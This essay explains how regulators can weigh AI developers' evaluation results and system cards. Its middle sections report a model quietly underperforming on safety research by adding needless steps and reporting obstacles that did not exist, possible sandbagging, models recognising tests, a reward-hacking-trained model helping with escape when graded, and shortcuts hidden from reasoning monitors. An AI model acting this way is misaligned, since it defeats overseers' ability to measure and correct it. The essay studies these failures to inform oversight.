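Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind arguments like this one. They identify three assumptions about existing models: that evaluators have considered every relevant threat, that the stand-in task is a good measure of the dangerous one, and that the elicitation was adequate.

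The assumption about threats fails if an attacker could take a route that the developer left out. In the example, the developer imagined a beginner who needs help in the laboratory. A model might also help with planning or avoiding detection, and a troubleshooting test covers neither. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to justify this assumption for misuse if they work with specialists who can find every route that malicious people would find. That is harder when those people have a government's resources, and harder still when the concern is a model acting on its own, because the model might notice routes that no human has considered.

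A low score on a stand-in task is reassuring only if success on that task is necessary for success at the dangerous one. If a model could help a novice without being good at troubleshooting, perhaps by suggesting a method that seldom fails, a low troubleshooting score proves little. A high score is alarming only if success on the test is close to sufficient for the dangerous task. Regulators should therefore ask for a different justification depending on whether the developer argues that the model is safe or dangerous. Troubleshooting is probably neither necessary nor sufficient, so a high or low score should change a regulator's view only somewhat. A closer stand-in is a human uplift study, which measures how much a model improves people's performance at a harmful task or a safe substitute for one.

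The cut-off is the weakest link in this example. OpenAI took the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, which falls around the third-highest score, so two or three people largely determined the figure. It also compares the model with experts, whereas the claim is about novices. A novice might answer almost none of these questions. A model that scores 30% would miss the cut-off and still know far more than the person it was advising, so the result would not support the claim even if every other link held. A threshold based on novices' own scores, with and without the model, would fit the claim much better. (OpenAI does not make this argument about Astra, which scored above the threshold.)

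Small doubts also add up. Five steps connect the six links. If a regulator is 90% confident in each step, and the steps fail independently, its confidence that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If any step fails, the test no longer gives the regulator a reason to believe the claim, though the claim may still be true.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude from this that regulation should require developers to publish their assumptions and justifications, as far as that is safe, and to have outside experts review them. For high-risk systems, they would let development continue only if the experts judged the assumptions very likely to hold. They also write that developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions well. An agency that adopted their rule in full would therefore have to stop a good deal of frontier development. A legislature could choose that, but an official weighing a developer's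 published results under existing law probably can't.

Their argument contains a more modest principle that any official can use. If a developer has not justified its assumptions, nobody should infer anything beyond the specific test. A regulator can apply this by narrowing the claim until the evidence supports it. "This version of the model, with these tools, answered 30% of 156 questions correctly" deserves a lot of weight, "It is worse at troubleshooting than the best of 12 experts" slightly less, and "It gives novices no meaningful help" very little. The narrow claims are still useful. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best forms of evidence on safety.

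Writing a rule requires a longer argument, because a rule has to cover models nobody has built yet. To address this, developers usually look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the precursors may not come first, or may arrive so soon before the dangerous capability that nobody tests the model in between. Evaluators might earn trust through a record of accurate forecasts, but no such record existed when Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024.

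### Getting a model to do its best

A capable model can look harmless if evaluators don't draw out its full abilities. When testing for misuse, evaluators can guard against this by giving themselves an advantage over attackers. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators test a version without safety training and train it further on the task, while the public gets only a monitored service. If the evaluators still can't get the model to do the task, attackers with less access probably can't either.

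That reasoning does not hold for a model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download. Attackers can do the same extra training, and they have more time. The reasoning also weakens after release, as people discover better prompts and tools. For a model acting on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, so evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart find it unclear how anyone could show that they had. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged the general difficulty when the company launched Astra: "As the models become more capable, understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

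Refusals complicate the score, because a model that declines to answer might be unable to help or merely unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes in Astra's capability tests, which accounts for the higher of the model's two scores on TroubleshootingBench. Martino Lena describes this as a choice about whether to risk overstating the model's ability or missing it, and objects that the card does not distinguish this choice from a technical decision. Counting refusals as successes is the cautious choice for anyone worried about dangerous knowledge. A regulator should start from the higher figure when asking what Astra might be able to do, but needs a separate safeguard test to find out how well its refusals protect the public.

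But the adjustment catches only open refusals. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi recounts that OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra quietly doing poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. The researchers then built a coding test with closely matched tasks, some framed as safety research and others as capabilities research. Astra completed about 16% of the items on a hidden marking scheme under the capabilities framing and about 10% under the safety framing. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. In most of the original sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

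Marcus Williams of OpenAI wrote that there was no evidence the underperformance was strategic. He suggested a simpler explanation, that Astra treats these tasks as suspicious but does not openly refuse them. This is less worrying than deliberate sabotage, but it makes biology results harder to interpret, because questions about dangerous pathogens are among the most suspicious-looking requests. If a model underperforms on such questions without refusing, its score will be too low, and adjusting for refusals will not correct it. Testing a helpful-only version may reduce the effect, but a regulator should ask whether anyone has checked that it does.

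OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored slightly lower on the tests for the High level of biological capability. The drop could reflect chance, refusals, or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). thezvi worries about sandbagging here, though more from a general concern than because of these scores. OpenAI was right to still classify the model as High, because the drop was small, the model is stronger in other areas, and a lower score is weak evidence of lower ability until someone has ruled out the other explanations.

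### No harmful answers in 300 attempts

OpenAI classifies its models as High and Google cannot rule out a similar level, so the argument for releasing such models depends heavily on safeguards. The developer's claim is then that the model, with its safeguards on, will not give a novice dangerous answers. Suppose a developer sends the safeguarded model 300 dangerous requests and reports no harmful answers.

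Even if a model gives 300 harmless answers in a row, its true rate of harmful answers could still be above zero. If it gives a harmful answer with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all 300 answers are harmless is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1%, this is about 4.9%, so the model would pass the test perfectly about one time in 20. A perfect result is even less likely at higher rates, so it excludes rates above about 1% at 95% confidence.

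Under the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is approximately 3/*n* after *n* attempts with no failures. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*. When *p* is small, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or 2.996/*n*. The developer needs 3,000 attempts without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%, and 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many attempts people make. At that rate, one person making 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and 10,000 dangerous requests from the public would produce about 100 harmful answers. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 clean attempts can't rule out 1%. This result may be enough to move the developer down a list of companies to inspect, but it is weak support for clearing a product that millions of people will use.

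The calculation also assumes that the tests were independent and that the grader recognised every harmful answer. If the developer ran 30 requests ten times each and the model always treats a given request the same way, there were only 30 independent attempts, and the limit rises to about 10%. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers, the original limit doubles to 2%. Regulators cannot make these corrections if the card reports only "0 out of 300".

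The most important assumption is that real attempts resemble the tested ones. The rule of three treats the 300 requests as a random sample of what people will try, but attackers don't choose at random. They rephrase requests, split them into parts that look harmless and share whatever works. If the developer tested only plain requests, a regulator can learn almost nothing from the result about disguised ones. Testing another 3,000 plain requests would only make the estimate for plain requests more precise.

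Developers encounter this gap themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods had revealed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. It concluded that test conditions will never perfectly match real use and that developers should combine testing with limited, monitored release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results are informative beyond the settings researchers tested.

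### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently in tests than in real use because it can tell them apart. Volkswagen's engineers cheated on emissions tests by writing software that detected laboratory conditions and turned on the full pollution controls only then. A capable AI model can recognise a test without anyone intending it to, and its behaviour may change for better or worse.

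The signs that a model is being tested are often mundane. OpenAI lists inconsistent responses from simulated tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that look as if they were placed to provoke a particular reaction. A test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during training meant to improve capabilities. If ordinary training produces this reasoning, regulators should expect evaluation awareness to keep rising. thezvi reads Google's report as showing much higher awareness in Gemini 4 Argon and mixed evidence on how much this affects the results.

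The best measurement so far of how often models recognise that they are being evaluated comes from OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how six models behaved on the Respecting Warnings test and in similar situations from real use, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. Depending on the model, the models stated in their reasoning that someone was evaluating them in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. These figures count only the awareness that a model put into words, so they are minimums.

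All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although most people would expect models to behave better when they recognised a test. Hsu and Arnesen attribute this to what the model thought was being tested. It succeeded in 46.1% of attempts overall, in 61.3% when its reasoning correctly identified respect for warnings as the purpose, and in 22.8% when it inferred that the test concerned resistance to prompt injection. In the last case, it presumably took the warning for an instruction planted by an attacker, which a well-behaved model ought to ignore.

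This is good evidence that a published rate can be far wrong, and that the error can make the developer look worse than it deserves. Regulators can't use it to correct other results, because Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases with real ones only approximately and studied one kind of behaviour in six models from one company. In a test of dangerous biology, a model that recognises the test's purpose might hold back, and the score would then understate the risk.

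Other evidence also suggests that a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. thezvi quotes a passage in which Gemini 4 Argon rejects a plan to hijack a compiler, the program that turns source code into software, because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That reason would disappear if the model concluded that no researcher was watching. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts an Anthropic experiment from August 2026, in which researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape its controls when asked in the ordinary way, but it did such things when the researchers told it that they would grade the task and made a grader visible. A safety test that looks like a graded exercise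 might therefore bring out behaviour that ordinary users would never see.

Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Mallen is more hopeful, because he thinks there is now "pretty strong evidence" that when current systems game their tasks, they are not doing it for any long-term goal beyond the task.

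Mallen addresses why models cheat, while Selsam addresses whether anyone will be able to find out. If Mallen is right about current systems, a distorted result is more likely to come from a model misreading what a grader wants than from a plan to deceive the regulator. Researchers can measure that kind of distortion by comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. But if Selsam is right about the trend, the same reassurance will be harder to produce for later models, so an official should not apply Mallen's conclusion to a new generation of models without new evidence.

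These problems affect comparisons between models less than they affect absolute rates. In the OpenAI study, the test underestimated every model, but models that did better on it still tended to do better in real use. A regulator can give some weight to a claim that one model respects warnings more often than another, at least within the same company and the same test, but should treat the percentages as uncertain by tens of points. It should also ask developers to report results separately for transcripts in which the model did and did not mention a test. If the results are similar, test awareness is less of a concern, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

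### When the measure improves and the behaviour does not

Training can also improve a measurement without improving the behaviour it measures. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of an accidental case. AI models sometimes earn a good grade in training without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading program. In one run, a penalty for these shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small, and Google did not use it in any released model.

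*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the model's reasoning contained terms related to hacking, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its actual solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

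As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silently. If the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts reflects a 26% rise in shortcuts, there were 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while those the model mentioned at least once would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer that tracked only the vocabulary could truthfully have reported a 61% improvement while the problem was getting worse.

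Google published the episode to explain why it avoids training models against the monitors that read their reasoning. A regulator should ask what a measurement depends on and whether training could have affected that directly. In OpenAI's simulation on internal coding tasks, monitors raised about half as many flags for Astra as for its predecessor, but Astra also has more control over the reasoning that the monitors read. OpenAI says that monitors may miss misbehaviour. The improvement may still be real, so the regulator should ask OpenAI to repeat the comparison using only what the models did, such as the files they changed and the restrictions they bypassed. If the flags still fall by half, Astra's better score probably reflects better behaviour.

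## Checking how thorough the testing and reporting were

A regulator can check whether a result supports a claim only if the developer has tested carefully and described the test in enough detail. A developer can be thorough in testing but not in reporting, or the reverse. It might test a model for months and publish only a paragraph, or describe a single weekend test in ten pages. Regulators usually see only the report. A detailed report doesn't prove that the testing was careful, but unlike a bare score, it gives an official the means to find out.

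### Questions to put to a system card

Several groups have listed what evaluators should disclose. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 earlier papers and proposes three principles and six features. Under the principles, evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The features are who did the testing, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work.

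Governments have since drawn up their own lists. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), sets a minimum of five items: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations (including statistical uncertainty) and any conflict of interest. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more technical detail. The network joins public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that the network completed the document around a meeting in Seoul this year. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run automated tests, mostly of capability. Its advice on settings, repetition and records also applies to a developer's own tests, but it is not a complete checklist because it leaves out safeguard tests,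 behaviour tests and studies with human participants, which support many of the most important claims in a system card.

STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting evaluations in model reports, initially covers chemical and biological tests and includes a three-page template. Evals-consensus, an initiative described in AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), is trying to find practices that people from government, industry and research can agree on. It uses the Delphi method, in which panel members rate proposals separately, see the others' ratings and then rate the proposals again. An agency could more easily request a practice that the panel agreed on, because developers would have helped endorse it, but the agreement would not show that the practice makes results more accurate.

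In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) instead extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers and turned them into detailed questions for evaluators. The lists overlap a good deal, and an official could reduce them to eight questions for any published result.

| Question | A useful answer | The risk if the answer is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which model did the developer test? | Version, settings, safeguards on or off, differences from the released product | The score may describe a model that nobody can use |
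| How many questions and attempts? | Distinct questions, attempts at each, and how the developer combined them | A best-of-ten result may look like an average |
| What tools, time and money? | Software tools, reasoning effort, staff time, spending limits | A low score may reflect a small budget |
| How did staff tune the set-up? | Settings they tried and rejected, and the questions they tuned on | The score may not carry over to new questions |
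| Who or what graded the answers? | The grader, its instructions and its error rate against human reviewers | Nobody can correct for grading mistakes |
| How uncertain is the score? | A range, and the method behind it | Small differences may look real |
| Which planned tests are missing? | A dated plan, with reasons for each change | The published tests may be an unrepresentative sample |
| What did the developer withhold? | A reason for each redaction, and who has seen the full version | An official cannot separate hazard from convenience |

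Missing information matters to the extent that it could plausibly change the regulator's conclusion. An official can judge which of two models is better at hacking without knowing what the test cost, but needs to know the cost to judge whether a low score shows the limit of a model's ability, because a larger budget might have produced a higher score. ISED similarly recommends that disclosure be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact.

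### How the answers change a result

Developers test many intermediate versions of a model during training, and the version behind a score may not be the one on sale. *Evaluation Cards* includes questions about this, and about earlier versions whose test results the developer did not report. Even the same version can perform differently under different technical settings. The International Network warns that a model may run in a degraded state that the overall score does not reveal, and advises evaluators to record the version, the provider, the code and every relevant setting. OpenAI, for example, replaced GPT-6 Astra's health scores after it found a faulty configuration. Customers also use the model as part of a system that includes tools and safeguards. According to AISI, members of the network agree that evaluators should test systems as well as models, but have not agreed on how to do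 so.

The number of attempts can change a score even when the model's ability stays the same. Suppose a model completes a hacking task on 10% of its attempts. A developer could report 10%, or the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Both figures are accurate. The second is more relevant to misuse because an attacker can usually try again, while a company deciding whether to rely on the model for routine work needs the first. Similarly, Gray Swan estimated that an attacker allowed 15 attempts had an 8.5% chance of success against Astra. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, that would be only about 0.6% per attempt, and a card that gave only the smaller figure would have been correct but much too reassuring.

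Tuning raises a similar problem. Evaluators try different prompts and settings to bring out a model's ability, and if they do this on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will partly reflect those particular questions. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it recommends using a handful of questions for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a small test, this leaves few questions for the final score. A quarter of TroubleshootingBench's 156 questions is only 39, which gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

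Tuning on the final questions of a capability test makes a model look more capable, so a regulator worried about dangerous abilities can tolerate some of it. But if a developer tunes a safeguard against the same attacks used to test it, the product will look safer than it is. Regulators should therefore press hardest for safeguard tests that use attacks the developer didn't tune against.

Developers often use another AI model to grade answers, because people can't read tens of thousands of them. The International Network advises evaluators to compare the automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. An official should ask what share of the harmful answers the grader caught, as well as how often it agreed with human reviewers overall. If one answer in 100 is harmful, a grader that marks every answer harmless will agree with the reviewers 99% of the time but catch none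 of the harmful answers.

Most scores also need a range, because a different set of similar questions would have produced a somewhat different score. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A rough formula for the range is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of independent questions. A second model that scored 87 might be no better. Even if it got every question the first model got right, plus four more, two equally good models that differed on four questions would split them that unevenly one time in eight. Larger tests give narrower ranges. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, and if these count as independent, the margin is about 1.4 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain its eight-point lead over Opus 5.5. However,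 the range only accounts for chance in the choice of questions, so a precise score can still come from a bad grader or a badly chosen task.

A regulator can find missing tests only by comparing the card with an earlier plan. Researchers in many fields preregister their studies by recording their methods and aims before they collect data, and the International Network considers this best practice for AI evaluations too. Preregistration matters even when a developer acts in good faith. Suppose a company runs 20 independent comparisons between a new model and an old one, and nothing has really changed. If it counts a difference as real when chance would produce one that large only 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one such difference. An official who sees that comparison without the other 19 will probably believe the difference is real.

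### What developers report in practice

Staufer and colleagues used their own template to score 20 reports on advanced models, which developers and outside testers published between 2023 and early 2025. They gave each heading 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for a comprehensive account, and the average was 0.86. The reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Only three of the 20 described the evaluators' background.

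Three reports on OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, can be compared. OpenAI's own card scored 1 on every heading except selection and payment, where it scored 0. The report by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, earned the same scores except for a 0 on assumptions. The UK institute's report was fuller, with 2s for justification, limitations and scope, but it also had nothing on selection and payment. So outside evaluators, who often work in short testing periods, don't always report more than developers do. The company's name isn't a reliable guide to thoroughness either, since four documents from Google DeepMind had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

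These scores measure only reporting, so a report that disclosed and justified having no review would have earned a 2 for review. The sample also ends before the 2026 cards, which may do better. The survey is still the most relevant one available for dangerous capabilities, because it includes the reports in which METR and the UK institute examined those capabilities.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey on a different subject, examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources published afterwards, most of them by outsiders. It scored them from 0 to 3 on their reporting of bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A topic scored 0 if it was never mentioned, 1 for a vague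 statement such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result without much context, and 3 for a description full enough to interpret the result. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64.

That difference is large, but the comparison is uneven. The team found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each topic, and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. An outside study was therefore usually included because it had evaluated a topic in some detail, while a developer's report scored zero on every topic it skipped. The gap probably overstates how much more careful outsiders are when both groups study the same thing. It is better evidence that developers leave many topics out. For example, only 8.06% of first-party reports mentioned labelling and moderation labour.

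Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025. Some gaps seem to exist because nobody has a reliable way to measure certain harms, but others come from choice. Developers used to report environmental impact fairly consistently and then largely stopped, so they were evidently able to do it. One interviewee from a company said that evaluations often run only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews, mostly with people in Europe and North America, are too few to show how common that attitude is.

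A regulator should not use the 0.77 to mark down a biology or hacking result. The survey excluded cooperative evaluations by bodies such as METR and the UK institute because they covered subjects outside its scope, such as biosecurity. It also did not judge whether any test was sound. Developers may well report more fully on catastrophic risks because their own safety policies include commitments on those risks. The survey shows that a long card can contain almost nothing on an important topic. Anthropic publishes some of the longest cards, yet its reports in the sample averaged 0.51 and scored zero on environmental costs.

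In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues checked the basic technical settings reported with about 102,000 published results, each a model's score on one test. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule lacked at least one detail that another team would need to repeat the test, such as the settings that control how the model generates its answers. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same combination, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details and developers supplied none. Software gathered the results from public sources, so it may have missed some details that were published. Few of the missing settings could be dangerous to publish, so this gap is easy to close.

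### Scoring a biology result

The TroubleshootingBench result in the Astra card can be scored on the 0-to-2 scale from *Audit Cards*. OpenAI explains who wrote the questions, how many there are and how the writers disguised published procedures, which earns a 2 for test construction. It earns another 2 for giving the score with and without an adjustment for refusals. OpenAI also explains where its cut-off came from and calls the figure indicative, which earns a 2 for disclosure even if the cut-off itself is weak.

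The number of attempts is harder to tell from the scores. Astra scored 48.44% before the adjustment and 63.46% after it. The adjusted score matches 99 correct answers out of 156, but no whole number of correct answers gives 48.44%, since 75 gives 48.08% and 76 gives 48.72%. For the unadjusted score, OpenAI must have averaged several attempts, given partial credit or used a different total. None of these is suspicious, but a regulator has to know which one applies before calculating a precise range.

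An approximate range is still possible. If all 156 questions are independent, the range around 48.44% is about 41% to 56%, which is above the 36.4% cut-off. But the questions come in groups of three about the same procedure, and a model that misunderstands a procedure may get all three wrong. In the worst case there are only 52 independent items, and the range widens to between 35% and 62%, which includes the cut-off. The adjusted score's range is above the cut-off even in the worst case, where it starts at about 50%.

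Better tools or more time could only have raised Astra's score, so they would not change the conclusion that it passed the cut-off, and questions about them can wait. Grading errors could change that conclusion. With no credit for refusals, Astra's score would fall to the cut-off if a quarter of the answers the grader marked correct were wrong. An official with time for one request should therefore ask how often human reviewers overturned the grader.

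For a reassuring result, the official would reverse the order of the questions and ask for the elicitation record first. If a weaker model scored 30%, its range would reach about 37% even with 156 independent questions, so the test could not rule out a true score above the cut-off. Any skimping on prompts, tools or time would make that even harder to rule out. Until the developer supplied the record, the official would give little weight to the claim that the model was below the cut-off.

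### When paperwork passes for care

Officials who score reports risk rewarding good paperwork. The sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues found a comparable problem in American courts when they analysed 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 (*When Organizations Rule*, 2011). Judges increasingly took the mere presence of structures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to defer to these structures when the people suing had little power, and when the legal theory depended on features of the employer that a judge could not observe directly.

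Regulators who read system cards are in a similar position, because they cannot observe the testing and the people whom a model might harm have no part in writing the card. A safety framework, a review board and a 200-page report may well improve the testing, but a careless company would also produce them if it knew that regulators looked for them. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that publicising gaps in reporting could encourage superficial compliance, and ISED warns that rigid templates invite gaming. If an agency awarded points for each completed heading, companies would soon complete every heading, whether or not they had tested thoroughly.

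The analogy isn't exact, because the employers' policies were evidence about how a workplace was run, while a well-reported test contains measurements that can reflect badly on the company. A regulator can use that difference by choosing one important claim in the card, preferably at random, and checking it against the plan, the settings, a sample of transcripts and the grades. The developer deserves credit for thoroughness if the regulator can recalculate the score and get the published result. If the regulator finds only a description of the company's review process, it has learned only that the company has one.

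This also protects smaller developers, for whom long reports are a heavy burden. A four-page report that answers all eight questions should count for more than a long one that answers three.

### Withheld details and confidential submission

Evaluators sometimes have good reason to leave information out of a report. ISED identifies three kinds of material they may need to withhold: test data containing dangerous information, attack methods that would help malicious users, and test questions that could end up in later models' training data and spoil the test. For example, a biology test published with its answers might amount to instructions for causing harm. Evaluators can still explain how they built and checked the data and provide harmless invented examples.

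Security does not excuse everything, however. The model's version, the number of attempts, the grader's error rate and the range around a score would rarely help anyone to make a weapon. The prompts that got past a safeguard certainly might. A developer should therefore redact item by item and give a reason for each redaction, which Staufer and colleagues consider a simple way to protect sensitive information and one with ample precedent. An official should question a card that withholds a whole test when only the questions are dangerous. (Whether a refusal also reveals something about the developer's motives is a separate matter.)

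Confidential submission, in which the developer publishes a redacted card and gives the agency the full version, deals with much of the remaining problem. Officials then weigh the result on the full evidence and tell the public which parts they examined and whether the published summary was fair. ISED takes this layered approach, with more detail for governments and other trusted bodies than for the public. An agency without enough specialists could rely on an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information check developers' safety claims.

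Confidential submission has drawbacks. The public has to trust the agency's reading of the data, and academics who might have spotted an error never see it. The agency becomes a target for spies and thieves, and a leaked test is useless afterwards. Courts may expect an agency to disclose the data behind a general rule, so confidential submission works best for decisions about a single developer. A regulator should accept it only for material that would be harmful to publish.

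A developer could also rewrite a secret plan after seeing the results. *Evaluation Cards* mentions a remedy, the cryptographic commitment. Before testing, the developer runs its plan through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publishes only the fingerprint. The plan stays secret, but changing even one word would produce a different fingerprint. When the regulator later receives the plan in confidence, it recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it matches the published one. A dishonest developer could still commit to several plans and reveal the one that suited it, so the regulator should require a single fingerprint for each model and set a deadline for publishing it.

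## Checking consistency over time, across audiences and against other measurements

A published fingerprint of a test plan would let a regulator check whether the developer had rewritten it. Without one, the regulator can still look for changes by comparing the result with the developer's earlier and later reports on the same model, with what the developer tells investors, customers and other regulators about it, and with other people's measurements. Consistency is one of the Skidmore factors, but a mismatch is only a reason to look for the cause. The developer may have learned something new, made a mistake, measured something different or told each audience what that audience wanted to hear, and only the last reflects badly on its honesty.

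### Comparing successive reports

Before comparing scores from two reports, an official should check that the questions, scoring rule and threshold stayed the same. If any of them changed, the official can ask the developer to run both versions of the test on one model. Suppose an old model scored 60% on the old test and a new model scored 72% on the new test. If the old model scores 70% on the new test, about ten of the twelve points came from the change in the test and two from the change in the model.

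To compare texts, the official can list what the later document adds, revises and omits. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* does this with the registration statement Anthropic filed before first selling shares to the public. Omissions are the easiest to miss. A table of contractual obligations stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the public filing of 26 October 2026. Some changes merely reflect new business developments.

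Regulators should not give a developer's results less weight because it revised them after new evidence and explained why. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon, though no higher than "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it did so after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous use. The new rating deserves more weight than the old one, because a company that wanted to hide the gap could have left the rating alone. The regulator should still recheck any earlier conclusion that relied on those classifiers.

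Anthropic also disclosed a change of threshold. The contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on changes to its safety policy, with separate entries for the thresholds on automated AI research and on novel biological and chemical weapons. A regulator who reads "below the threshold" in both the February and August reports therefore knows that the phrase means something different in each.

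Two Anthropic documents about Claude Opus 4.6 show how an unannounced change in reporting can mislead. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It relied mainly on this survey because most of its autonomy tests had become saturated. In the system card, Anthropic disclosed that five people had at first given answers other than "unlikely". It followed up with them and wrote that they had either been forecasting a different threshold or grown more pessimistic on reflection. In the February risk report, it wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined".

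METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains what was wrong with that sentence. One of the five never directly answered the question. The other fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, but that was the lowest option, so someone who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. METR dropped its objection to the sentence from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. METR still thought the report's evidence was too weak to establish its conclusion, although it agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence.

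Meta silently changed which model it was testing when it evaluated Llama 4, released in 2025. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Anyone who read the scores as describing one model would have credited it with a combination of abilities that perhaps no single version had.

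If a developer changes its test set between two reports without saying so, a regulator should give almost no weight to the trend between them, but may still give the latest score some weight if the developer documents it properly. If the developer can't explain the change when asked, the regulator has grounds to trust its other undocumented statements less.

Explaining a change does more to preserve trust in a developer's measurements than in its promises. In 2026, Anthropic openly replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, with version 3.0. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and that Anthropic can change the new text at any time. A policy change made openly is no reason to doubt Anthropic's test scores, but regulators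 should be slow to rely on what the policy says Anthropic will do at a future threshold.

### What the developer tells other audiences

Developers describe the same work to several audiences, and the figures can look inconsistent. Anthropic told investors in its registration statement that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. It told the public that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, with human oversight. Staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that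 the company's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace.

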